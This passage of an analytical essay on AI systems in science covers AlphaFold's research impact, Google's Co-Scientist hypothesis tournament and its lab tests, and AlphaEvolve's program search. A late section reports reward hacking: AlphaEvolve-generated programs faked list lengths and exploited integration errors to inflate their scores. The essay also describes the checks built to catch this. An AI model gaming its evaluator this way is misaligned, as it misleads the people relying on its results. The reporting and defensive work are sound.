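| Propose hypotheses | Pauli's team, using AlphaFold's output | Suggesting a complex of three sperm proteins |
| Define success | People | AlphaFold's developers set its training target; Pauli's team decided what would confirm the idea |
| Search for candidates | AlphaFold | Finding a likely shape for Tmem81 among all the possible ones |
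| Test against the world | Pauli's team | Running further experiments |
| Judge and decide what comes next | Pauli's team | Accepting the result and publishing it |

AlphaFold did only the search by itself, but its contribution was larger than one row of a table suggests, because the team might never have considered Tmem81 without the prediction.

### Effects on research and drug discovery

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analyzed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, after matching them on their earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, but published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold, yet the AlphaFold group saw no increase in clinical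 citations. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this analysis independent, although the company supported the work. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, since scientists who take up a new tool early may already be more ambitious.

Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. It found no change in how many papers the structural biologists published, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%.

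Hill and Stein compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did not. Only about 8% of the proteins in a curated database had one. AlphaFold's predictions added little to what biologists knew about those proteins but a great deal to what they knew about the rest. Across 546,646 proteins, basic research on those without an earlier structure grew by 16–25% relative to the others, and the gap had reached 35–40% by 2024. Papers on how these proteins relate to disease took longer to increase.

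In early drug research, however, Hill and Stein found no significant shift toward the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to or affect a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish much of this work, so the study can't rule out an effect. Hill and Stein think it more likely that scientists still know too little about what the newly predicted proteins do than that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting. They doubt the second explanation because a US government program estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

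Researchers also disagree about whether AlphaFold leads biologists toward unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans studied about 530,000 proteins and estimated AlphaFold's effect from the share of each protein that it predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, new experimental structures rose by 41% and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 appeared.

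These results conflict less than they seem to. A field-wide decline can stop even if AlphaFold's most direct effect is to encourage follow-up work. Biologists can also use a predicted structure to study what an unfamiliar protein does without determining its structure by experiment, which would explain why Hill and Stein found more papers on such proteins while Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total number of experimental structures, which is compatible with a 41% rise for well-predicted proteins if laboratories moved their effort to these from other proteins.

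### What a structure leaves unknown

The history of saquinavir, an HIV drug that Hill and Stein use as their example, shows how much other work a drug requires. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers found that HIV could not produce infectious particles when mutations disabled an enzyme called HIV-1 protease, which made it a promising drug target. Structural biologists first reported the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into it and block it. Regulators approved saquinavir in 1995, unusually fast because they had created quicker reviews for the epidemic.

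A program like AlphaFold might have supplied the 1989 structure sooner, but researchers would still have needed experiments with mutations to show that the virus depends on the enzyme. They also cannot tell from a target's shape whether a drug is safe. They have to find out how the body absorbs the drug and breaks it down, and whether it damages organs or DNA.

Proteins also move, but AlphaFold 2 produces what Hassabis calls a "static snapshot". AlphaFold 3 still has this problem. One of its test cases was cereblon, a protein that binds thalidomide and related drugs. Cereblon is open when nothing is attached and closes around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape with or without a drug. A chemist who trusted the prediction would be wrong about the protein's shape before a drug binds.

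### How good a precedent it is

The suddenness of AlphaFold's success does support Hassabis's optimism. After largely stalling for more than a decade, CASP scores began to climb, and AlphaFold 2 reached near-experimental accuracy within two contests. Lupas and colleagues suspected that the problem had been too hard for the human mind to solve. A long record of slow progress in some part of medicine is therefore weak evidence that progress there will stay slow.

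AlphaFold addressed a single problem that took the same form for every protein, whereas curing disease involves many different problems. A program that predicted toxicity perfectly would not reveal what causes lupus, and a cure for one cancer may do nothing for another. Progress on disease also takes much longer to measure. CASP can compare a predicted structure with a measured one as soon as both are available, but a clinical trial of one drug may take years.

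The data may be the hardest part to reproduce. Hassabis told Manyika that the known structures were "just about enough" for AlphaFold to learn from. Journals had by then required scientists to contribute to the archive of those structures for decades. Drug companies, by contrast, often keep the results of their own experiments private.

AlphaFold is a better precedent for individual problems within drug research. Mohnen and Gans say that how proteins bind their partners had historically not been clearly defined as a computational problem, yet AlphaFold 3 has made substantial progress on it. Predicting toxicity could be another candidate if companies pooled their results, including the failures, and agreed on a blind test. Someone would first have to persuade them to do that, because an AI system would need the pooled results to learn from.

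## Co-Scientist: the machine proposes hypotheses and scientists choose which to test

CASP could score AlphaFold by comparing its predictions with measured protein shapes. Co-Scientist accepts almost any research problem that a scientist can put into words, and most of the hypotheses it returns are untested, so its developers needed other ways to judge them. They had the system rank its own ideas, asked experts for their opinions, and tested a small number of proposals in the laboratory.

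*Nature* published the paper by Gottweis and colleagues on May 19, 2026, 15 months after the first version appeared online. It published a paper the same day on Robin, a comparable system from the research organization FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasize that a scientist would always be involved.

### The path of a research goal through the agents

Suppose a researcher wants a drug that might slow acute myeloid leukemia. She writes a research goal, which can be one sentence or several pages, and adds constraints, such as requiring a test her laboratory can afford. Co-Scientist turns these into a plan with criteria for judging proposals, such as novelty and feasibility. Her wording therefore partly determines how hypotheses will be judged before the system generates any.

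The supervisor agent is a program that divides the work among six other agents. It controls which agent runs next, how much computing power each gets, and when the work stops.

The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers and looks for gaps in them. It also stages debates in which the Gemini model plays several experts, who question an idea over many turns and end with an improved version. These debates can expose a weak argument, but the experts' views are not independent because one model plays every part.

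One hypothesis might be that leukemia cells make proteins so fast that many come out misfolded, and that an enzyme called IRE1α helps the cells survive the resulting stress. A drug that blocks the enzyme should then kill the cells. The reflection agent reviews hypotheses like this one much as a journal referee would. It first discards obvious failures in a quick check without searching. It then reviews the rest at greater length against published papers, including whether somebody has already proposed the same idea.

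For a deeper check, the reflection agent breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each one separately. In the leukemia example, the assumptions are that the cells are under this kind of stress, that they need IRE1α to survive it, and that the drug can block the enzyme at a dose healthy cells tolerate. A false assumption may invalidate the hypothesis, or it may concern a detail that another agent can fix.

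These reviews depend on what researchers have published. Gottweis and colleagues list missing negative results among the system's limits, since laboratories seldom publish their failures. If three teams had tried and failed to treat leukemia by blocking IRE1α but never published the results, the reflection agent would find nothing against the idea. It might even rate the idea as more novel because no paper mentioned it.

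The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are. Over hours of work, the system may produce ten versions of the IRE1α idea, and grouping them keeps near-duplicates from filling the final list. The ranking agent also uses these measurements to match similar ideas against each other in a tournament.

The evolution agent makes new hypotheses from ones that have done well. It may combine two ideas, simplify one, or look for something unlike the current leaders. It leaves the originals unchanged and enters each new version in the tournament, so a revision can't replace a good idea without beating it.

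Finally, the meta-review agent looks for patterns in all the reviews and debates. If many proposals have lost because they did not address damage to healthy blood cells, it adds a warning to the other agents' instructions for the next round. This can improve later proposals without retraining the underlying model. The meta-review agent also writes the final overview for the scientist.

Co-Scientist can also use other programs. Google DeepMind (2026) is testing a version that can use AlphaFold in selected research collaborations. In those projects, an agent can submit AlphaFold queries that a biologist would otherwise submit.

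Scientists can intervene at several points, but the process depends on them at only some of these.

| Point in the process | What a scientist does | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Writes the research goal and its constraints | Yes |
| During the run | Refines the goal, or directs the system to particular papers or ideas | No |
| During the run | Reviews the system's hypotheses or enters new ones in the tournament | No |
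| After the run | Chooses which proposals to test | Yes, if anyone is to test them |
| In the laboratory | Designs the final experiment, runs it and interprets the result | Yes |

A scientist doesn't have to intervene between writing the goal and reading the overview. The developers hope to eventually connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, which could run some of the experiments.

### The tournament and its Elo ratings

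The ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time. It uses a simulated debate of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single-turn comparison, which takes less computation, for weaker ones. Each result changes the Elo ratings of both hypotheses. Arpad Elo devised this rating method for chess players, and under it an unexpected win raises a rating more than an expected one.

Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

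E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The expected score is the chance that A wins, if draws are impossible. After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one match can move a rating.

If the IRE1α idea has a rating of 1,300 and is matched against a new idea rated 1,200, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win earns the IRE1α idea 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and the new idea loses the same number. If the new idea wins, it gains about 20.5 points and the IRE1α idea loses as many, which leaves them at roughly 1,220 and 1,280.

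The method lets the system sort a large number of ideas without comparing every pair, and the supervisor agent uses the results to decide which ideas deserve more computing time. But unlike in chess, a language model decides who wins, so a hypothesis can rise because it is persuasive, well written or similar to the model's training data. The ratings are also relative, so the best of 100 poor ideas will finish far above 1,200.

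### How good the ideas are

Gottweis and colleagues used Elo ratings for their largest evaluation, which covered 203 research goals. The ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on a goal. The higher ratings suggest that later ideas did better in the tournament, but they can't establish that those ideas were better science, because the system that wrote them also judged them.

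In the February 2025 version of the paper, the team checked Co-Scientist's Elo ratings against known answers by running it on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings are therefore some guide to correctness, at least for questions that already have an answer. This test doesn't show whether they are also a guide for an untested idea about leukemia.

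The second evaluation used 15 research goals written by experts, who also supplied their own best guesses at solutions. Co-Scientist's ideas received higher Elo ratings than those of several other language models. The goals were more realistic than exam questions, but Co-Scientist still produced the ratings itself.

For 11 of the 15 goals, experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from best to worst. Co-Scientist had the best mean rank, 2.36. If the experts had had no preference, every system would have averaged 2.5.

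This is a very small lead. With one ranking for each goal, a mean of 2.36 means the ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 for no preference. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, Co-Scientist would have averaged 2.36 or better about four times in ten. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts rated its ideas 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact on average, which suggests they found them fairly original and moderately important.

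The result matters because the agents, debates and tournament use far more computing power than asking a language model a single question. Eleven goals are too few to show whether experts can see the benefit. The comparison is also dated, since Co-Scientist and its competitors ran on models from around the start of 2025. This evaluation offers little support for Google DeepMind's description of Co-Scientist as "reliable", and the laboratory tests are more informative.

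### Leukemia: from 78,200 possible pairs to three drugs

The drug-repurposing project covered 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. That makes 78,200 possible pairs, and no group of oncologists could read a reasoned proposal for each. For acute myeloid leukemia, Co-Scientist cut the list to 30 ideas. The oncologists picked five drugs from these, and three worked in cells.

Co-Scientist removed nearly all of the candidates, but the experts also made a large cut, from 30 to five. How much credit they deserve depends on whether the 25 ideas they passed over would have worked. If 15 of them would have, the system's ranking was good and the experts added little, but if none would have, the experts found the few good ideas in a mediocre list.

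The paper describes a second run as "without oversight", but people wrote the goal and experts again chose which candidates to test. They picked three, and one worked. "Without oversight" can therefore describe only how the system produced its list, and the run doesn't separate the system's contribution from that of the people involved.

The successful candidate was KIRA6, a compound that blocks IRE1α. Researchers measured its IC50, the concentration that halves cell survival, in four leukemia cell lines and a non-leukemia control line. The last column compares each result with the control. Figures above 1 mean the leukemia cells were more sensitive than the control.

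| Cell line | IC50 (nanomolar) | Control IC50 divided by this IC50 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 | 1.25 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 | 0.21 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 | 0.10 |
| Non-leukemia control | 180 | 1 |

KIRA6 halved the survival of KG-1a cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, and the control cells needed 18 times as much. But NOMO-1 cells were barely more sensitive than the control cells, and HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells were less sensitive. Halving the survival of MOLM-13 cells took almost ten times the concentration that the control cells did. For a patient whose leukemia resembled MOLM-13, KIRA6 might harm other cells more than the cancer.

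One control line can't represent all the healthy tissue in a body, so these ratios are only a rough guide to safety. They do show why "active in leukemia cells" is a weaker result than it sounds. Researchers could next study what makes KG-1a so sensitive, because the answer might identify the patients whom such a drug could help. Repurposing normally saves time because a drug already has a safety record in patients, but KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that doctors do not prescribe, and it has no such record.

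The team also tested seven drug combinations. Doctors often treat leukemia with several drugs at once, partly because cells that survive one drug may not survive another. They also hope for synergy, in which two drugs together do more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if one drug leaves 60% of the cells alive and a second leaves 50%, the two together should leave 30% if they act independently. If only 10% survive, the drugs are synergistic.

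Drug combinations suit a system like Co-Scientist because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. The 2,300 approved drugs form more than 2.6 million pairs to consider for leukemia alone. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how far the evidence from AI-assisted research supports the claims made for it, describes the combinations as synergistic. But two drugs can also amplify each other's damage to a patient's healthy cells, so a combination needs the same comparison with a control as a single drug.

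Gottweis and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that success in vitro does not assure success in the clinic. A drug can kill cells in a dish but fail in a person because the body breaks it down too quickly, too little of it reaches the bone marrow, or the patient's cancer differs from cell lines grown in laboratories for decades. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns against treating a hypothesis that a laboratory can act on as a discovery. It recommends tying each result to a limited claim. For KIRA6, the claim would be that the compound strongly inhibited one of four leukemia cell lines relative to one control.

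### Liver fibrosis: two of three drugs

In the second biomedical test, the scientists asked for drug targets rather than drugs. The disease was liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue in a damaged liver that can lead to liver failure. They wanted new epigenetic targets, molecules that help switch genes on and off without changing the DNA itself, because these molecules might be keeping liver cells in a state that produces scar tissue.

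The research goal specified both the disease and the type of mechanism, and Co-Scientist proposed and ranked particular targets. Scientists then took three drugs that act on the suggested targets and tested them on human hepatic organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of liver cells grown in the laboratory. Two of the three reduced scarring.

Organoids are a better model of a liver than a flat layer of identical cells, because they contain several types of cell that influence one another. But they have no blood supply or immune system, both of which affect scarring in a patient. And a drug that prevents new scar tissue in an organoid over days or weeks may do little for a liver that has been scarring for 20 years.

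ArnoldIT's blog post *Google AI* (2025) relays a complaint from a writer named Gerard that people had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis. The report is secondhand and lacks details, so it is weak evidence by itself. If the complaint is right, it weakens the claim that Co-Scientist found something new, though the drugs would still have worked in the organoids. Earlier studies would also make their success less surprising.

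The complaint also points to a general problem with counting successes. A system that reads the literature can raise its success rate by proposing ideas that others have nearly proved. Two out of three would be extraordinary for wild guesses but ordinary for drugs with a good record against the same disease, so a reader needs to know how much evidence each drug had before Co-Scientist proposed it.

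### Bacterial gene transfer: an unpublished answer in two days

The third test used an existing result instead of a new experiment. A team at Imperial College London already knew the answer to a question about how genes spread among bacteria but had not yet published it. The researchers put the question to Co-Scientist to see whether it would reach the same answer.

The question involved bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage holds its DNA in a protein shell called a capsid and has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA into it. The tail's shape largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Bacteria carry phage satellites, stretches of DNA that depend on a phage to spread. *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation*, a 2026 review, notes that biologists have traditionally described satellites as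 "parasites of parasites". Many satellites carry genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance.

The Imperial team studied one family of satellites, called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which can make their own capsids but not their own tails. The team had found the same satellite in many different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts.

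Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages, and that the type of tail determines which species a capsid can enter. The hypothesis matched the main finding of the Imperial team's experiments, which were still going through peer review.

News reports, such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, contrasted the two days Co-Scientist took with the team's ten years. The comparison is unfair to the scientists because their decade, from about 2015, included discovering what needed explaining, forming the hypothesis and proving it by experiment. Co-Scientist only formed the hypothesis, and it started from a puzzle the team had spent years identifying. If the biologists had received the correct hypothesis at the start, they would still have needed to test it.

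José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, was astonished all the same. He emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and BGR reports that Google denied having seen the research. There is no public evidence that the unpublished results leaked.

The more serious criticism is that Co-Scientist had already received much of the answer. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* quotes a New Scientist article, which reported that Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how these satellites steal phage tails, and that Co-Scientist had been given this paper.

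The 2023 paper did not contain the whole answer, because the researchers then thought that a satellite could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell, which greatly widened the range of tails available and so the range of species it could reach. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the scientists back.

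If so, the system benefited from lacking an assumption that experts shared. This can be valuable because scientists who have worked on a problem for years may stop considering an option they ruled out early for a poor reason. But the experts' assumptions will be correct in most cases, and a system that ignores them will also ignore real limits. One success isn't enough to estimate how often ignoring such assumptions leads to useful hypotheses.

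The scientists' framing of the question narrowed the search further. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that the team based the question on a topic it had considered for more than ten years and had recently studied in unpublished experiments. Penadés said the group realized it had to set the same questions it had already explored. This was a reasonable way to build a test because the team could check the answer immediately. But people who know an answer find it hard to write a neutral question, because they know which facts matter, which to leave out, and that the problem has a solution.

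Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist received "only minimal background information" and reached the mechanism independently. They present the match as evidence that it can synthesize complex scientific information and form expert-level hypotheses. Penadés's account is compatible with theirs but more modest. He told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and that the system put the bits together.

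Critics do not dispute that Co-Scientist combined separate findings correctly, and Penadés does not claim that it invented the idea from nothing. They disagree over the word "independently". The word is accurate in that Co-Scientist had not seen the group's unpublished experiments, but it is misleading if it implies that the system worked without the group's earlier discoveries, which included the finding that the satellites steal tails.

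Connecting published findings is still useful because no biologist can read every relevant paper, and a connection between two of them may go unnoticed for years. But making such a connection falls well short of what Hassabis means by an intuitive leap. In the Einstein test, the machine has to reach the new concept without being given it, while Co-Scientist already had the central concept from the 2023 paper.

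The test resembled CASP in that the answer was not public. But CASP uses many proteins, and its organizers do not choose them because they expect a particular program to do well. The gene-transfer result is striking, but it is a single case, and nobody has yet run a comparable contest for hypotheses. The organizers of such a contest would collect dozens of unpublished findings from different laboratories, have someone who did not know the results write the questions, and report every failure.

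Co-Scientist also gave the Imperial team four other hypotheses. According to BGR, one of its suggestions was new to the scientists, who are now studying it. If experiments confirm it, that would be better evidence of Co-Scientist's ability than the original match, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

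## AlphaEvolve: automatic search against a score that people write

Co-Scientist's tournament relies on a language model to judge each hypothesis. AlphaEvolve's candidates are computer programs, and its evaluator runs each one and returns a number, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help a program that performs badly. But the method works only where somebody can write an evaluator. In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) rule out tasks that need experiments done by hand.

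### How the loop works

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list three things that a user supplies: a problem statement in plain language, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. The user marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database as the parent, along with a few other earlier programs as inspiration.
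2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores, the problem statement and any advice or research papers from the user.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change, usually by naming lines to remove and lines to put in their place. The 2025 version used a fast model for most proposals and a stronger, slower one for occasional better ideas.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change to the parent, which produces a new program.
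5. The evaluator runs the new program and returns one or more scores.
6. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the best programs become parents in later rounds.

AlphaEvolve keeps several different kinds of program in use, including some that score less well, because always choosing the top scorer as the parent would soon fill the database with near-copies of one program. Users can also arrange the evaluator in stages, so that a program has to pass easy tests before it gets tests that need more computation.

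Novikov and colleagues tested whether the loop adds anything to the language model. They gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier results, and it did clearly worse on both problems they tried.

AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluator. If it could, the easiest way to get a high score would be to rewrite the scoring.

### Fitting spheres around a sphere

The kissing-number problem is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, which Quanta Magazine (2025) illustrates with six pennies that fit snugly around another. In three dimensions it is 12. Mathematicians can extend the problem to higher dimensions by using more coordinates for each sphere's position, but they know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

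Counting the spheres in a valid arrangement and giving every invalid arrangement zero would guide the search poorly, because 593 spheres with one tiny overlap would score the same as a random heap. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a better score in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They fixed the number of spheres, gave each a radius of 1, and placed every center at distance 2 from the middle of the central sphere. If the distance d between two centers is less than 2, the pair adds 2 − d to a penalty. A total penalty of zero means that all the spheres fit.

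Suppose the task is to fit seven pennies around one. If six form a perfect ring and the seventh sits directly on top of one of them, the penalty is 2. If the seventh slides to a point midway between two others, its center is 1.04 from each of theirs and the penalty falls to 1.93. If all seven spread out evenly, each of the seven neighboring pairs adds about 0.264, for a total of 1.85. Each arrangement scores better than the last, but the penalty can't reach zero because seven pennies don't fit around one without overlapping.

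In 11 dimensions, 593 spheres have 6,523 coordinates, and the evaluator has to check 175,528 pairs. A computer can check them quickly, but a language model is unlikely to write down thousands of correct coordinates. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts got better results when they asked AlphaEvolve for a program that searches for arrangements within a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, instead of asking for the arrangement itself. Each program starts from the best arrangement so far, and its score depends on how much it improves that arrangement.

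Calling a language model takes much more time and computation than checking an arrangement, so AlphaEvolve can use one call to produce a program that tries millions of arrangements. It can also develop early-stage programs that make large gains from a random start and late-stage programs that make fine adjustments.

The method produced an arrangement of 593 spheres. The previous record was 592, set by Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*. Because computers round their numbers, the team accepted a penalty below about 10^−20 and then showed mathematically that an exact solution exists nearby.

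### The main results, and which records still stand

The best-known result in the white paper concerns matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly in graphics and AI. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers by the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers.

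The saving grows with size because a computer can divide a large grid into blocks and use the same method at every level. A 1,024×1,024 grid has five levels, so the count falls from 49^5, about 282 million, to 48^5, about 255 million, or 10% fewer. Novikov and colleagues add that earlier methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they either could not be repeated on blocks or worked only in an arithmetic with two numbers. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 grid sizes and matched it for 3×3 and 5×5.

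Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in its data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, so poor scheduling wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each job. The evaluator was a simulator built from records of past workloads. Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then across all of Google's machines, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

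Another program made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole run by 1%. A change to a chip design was less impressive, because software used later in the design process caught the same inefficiency. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers.

The white paper reports results on more than 50 mathematics problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested the problems behind most of these discoveries and advised on how to present those problems to the system.

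Many of the records were soon beaten. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents with different owners submit solutions, see one another's work and discuss it. The site took its problems from AlphaEvolve's list, and by May 2026 AI systems had beaten AlphaEvolve's score on 11 of the 15. The table gives seven examples. The autocorrelation problems concern how strongly a function can overlap with a shifted copy of itself. A difference basis is a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number up to some limit.

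| Problem | Better scores are | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Better result by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.5029 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 0.9626 |
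| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.4581 | 1.4557 | 1.4523 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | None listed |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.6340 | 2.6360 | None listed |

One agent raised the kissing-number record in 11 dimensions from 593 to 594 by replacing the overlap penalty with a smoother formula, then rounding the results, which were close to whole numbers, to get an exact arrangement. Agents later reached 604 by extending the same approach, and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (September 2026) still gives that as the latest result. EinsteinArena has no matrix multiplication problems, so it offers no evidence about whether the records for those problems stand.

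People have also improved on AlphaEvolve's results. Its first result on the second autocorrelation inequality was 0.8962, which two mathematicians raised to 0.9016. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961.

Other groups can now do this kind of search cheaply. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used a different open-source version to study how many 1s fit in a grid without forming a forbidden pattern. They found the exact answer in three cases, for less than $30 each.

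### How much the results owed to expert advice

Georgiev, Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in a November 2025 study. The system again matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The team reports failures as well as successes.

The failures show how much the user's knowledge matters. On difference bases, AlphaEvolve beat the old record only after the team showed it code for a classical construction, the Singer difference set. In another problem, about sets of points in a grid with q² points, it first found constructions that left out roughly q log q points. After the team told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, it soon found constructions that did so. Ignoring constant factors, these counts are about 92,000 and a million for q near 10,000.

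In Georgiev and colleagues' experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the particular problem used it. They did not run a controlled comparison, but the two examples support this. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

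### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how people outside Google DeepMind use AlphaEvolve. They spent nine months designing a web interface with internal experts, then gave it to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were skilled programmers. Each had a 45-minute introduction and then three months to work on problems of their choice in combinatorics, geometry and probability. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians after three or four weeks and analyzed their messages and experiment records.

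The participants created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each, and published several papers on their findings. Many of the experiments were short. One typical participant ran a series of brief experiments on a problem, changing the setup each time, before starting any that lasted days.

The study describes this work as two loops. In the inner loop, AlphaEvolve writes, runs and scores thousands of programs without help. In the outer loop, a mathematician decides what to look for, sets the constraints, examines the results and starts again with a revised experiment. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that the outer loop is now the bottleneck.

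They call one half of the outer loop "intentmaking" because users often discovered what they wanted by trying something and seeing what was wrong with it. One participant deliberately gave a vague description, expecting that correcting the system's guess would be easier than specifying everything in advance.

Another participant wanted to slice every edge of a structure with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found ordinary solutions but then stalled, because an attempt with one cut fewer received no credit unless it sliced every edge. The participant suggested partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges can be a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions and still prefer complete ones. Both suggestions changed how solutions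 would be scored without changing the mathematical question.

The other half is "sensemaking", or working out what the results mean. AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs, some more than 1,000 lines long, and nobody reads them all. Participants looked mainly at graphs of the scores and pictures of the mathematical objects. They also kept some experiments running after a good result to see whether a simpler solution would appear, or whether the first was luck.

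An assistant in the interface drafts all three parts of the setup, including the evaluator, from the user's description, so a participant who doesn't program may never write the scoring code. The participant still decides whether to accept the code, but has to recognize when it defines success badly.

The study is better evidence about how experts work with AlphaEvolve than about how well the system performs. All 11 participants were experienced researchers, and they could ask the developers for help in a shared channel. Computing costs did not limit them much. Everyone on the research team worked at Google DeepMind, some had built AlphaEvolve, and they were evaluating their own interface. The study had no comparison group using other software, so the published papers don't show how much AlphaEvolve sped up the work.

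### How reward hacking got past a fixed evaluator

Participants often found that a rising score meant AlphaEvolve was exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. In one case, a program created its own type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. If an evaluator gives one point for each item in a list, for example, a program could return a list that holds three items but has a reported length of 1,000. The evaluator would then give it 1,000 points instead of three, even though the evaluator's own code had not changed.

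Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem with an evaluator that estimated the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve found extremely irregular functions that exploited the method's errors and received impossibly high scores. The team says it would now allow only step functions, whose areas a computer can calculate exactly.

Bäuerle and colleagues added several tools to catch these flaws. Before starting a long experiment, users can run the starting program and evaluator in an isolated sandbox and inspect the scores and pictures. A "critique agent" also checks the setup against a list of known reward hacks. During the experiment, users can compare the main score with a second one, such as the number of rules a solution breaks.

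The critique agent caught common problems early, but reward hacking remained frequent, and participants often had to stop an experiment, close the loophole and start again. A list of known hacks is of limited use against a new one. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tools were simple first attempts and that they have little evidence of how well the tools work.

### Freedom inside the search

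AlphaEvolve can raise a score in many ways, including replacing the whole method in the starting program and inventing its own measures to guide the search. In the matrix work, it added a penalty to its program that pushed values toward whole numbers and halves, because the evaluator would round them. The penalty helped the program search, but only the evaluator's check determined whether the result counted.

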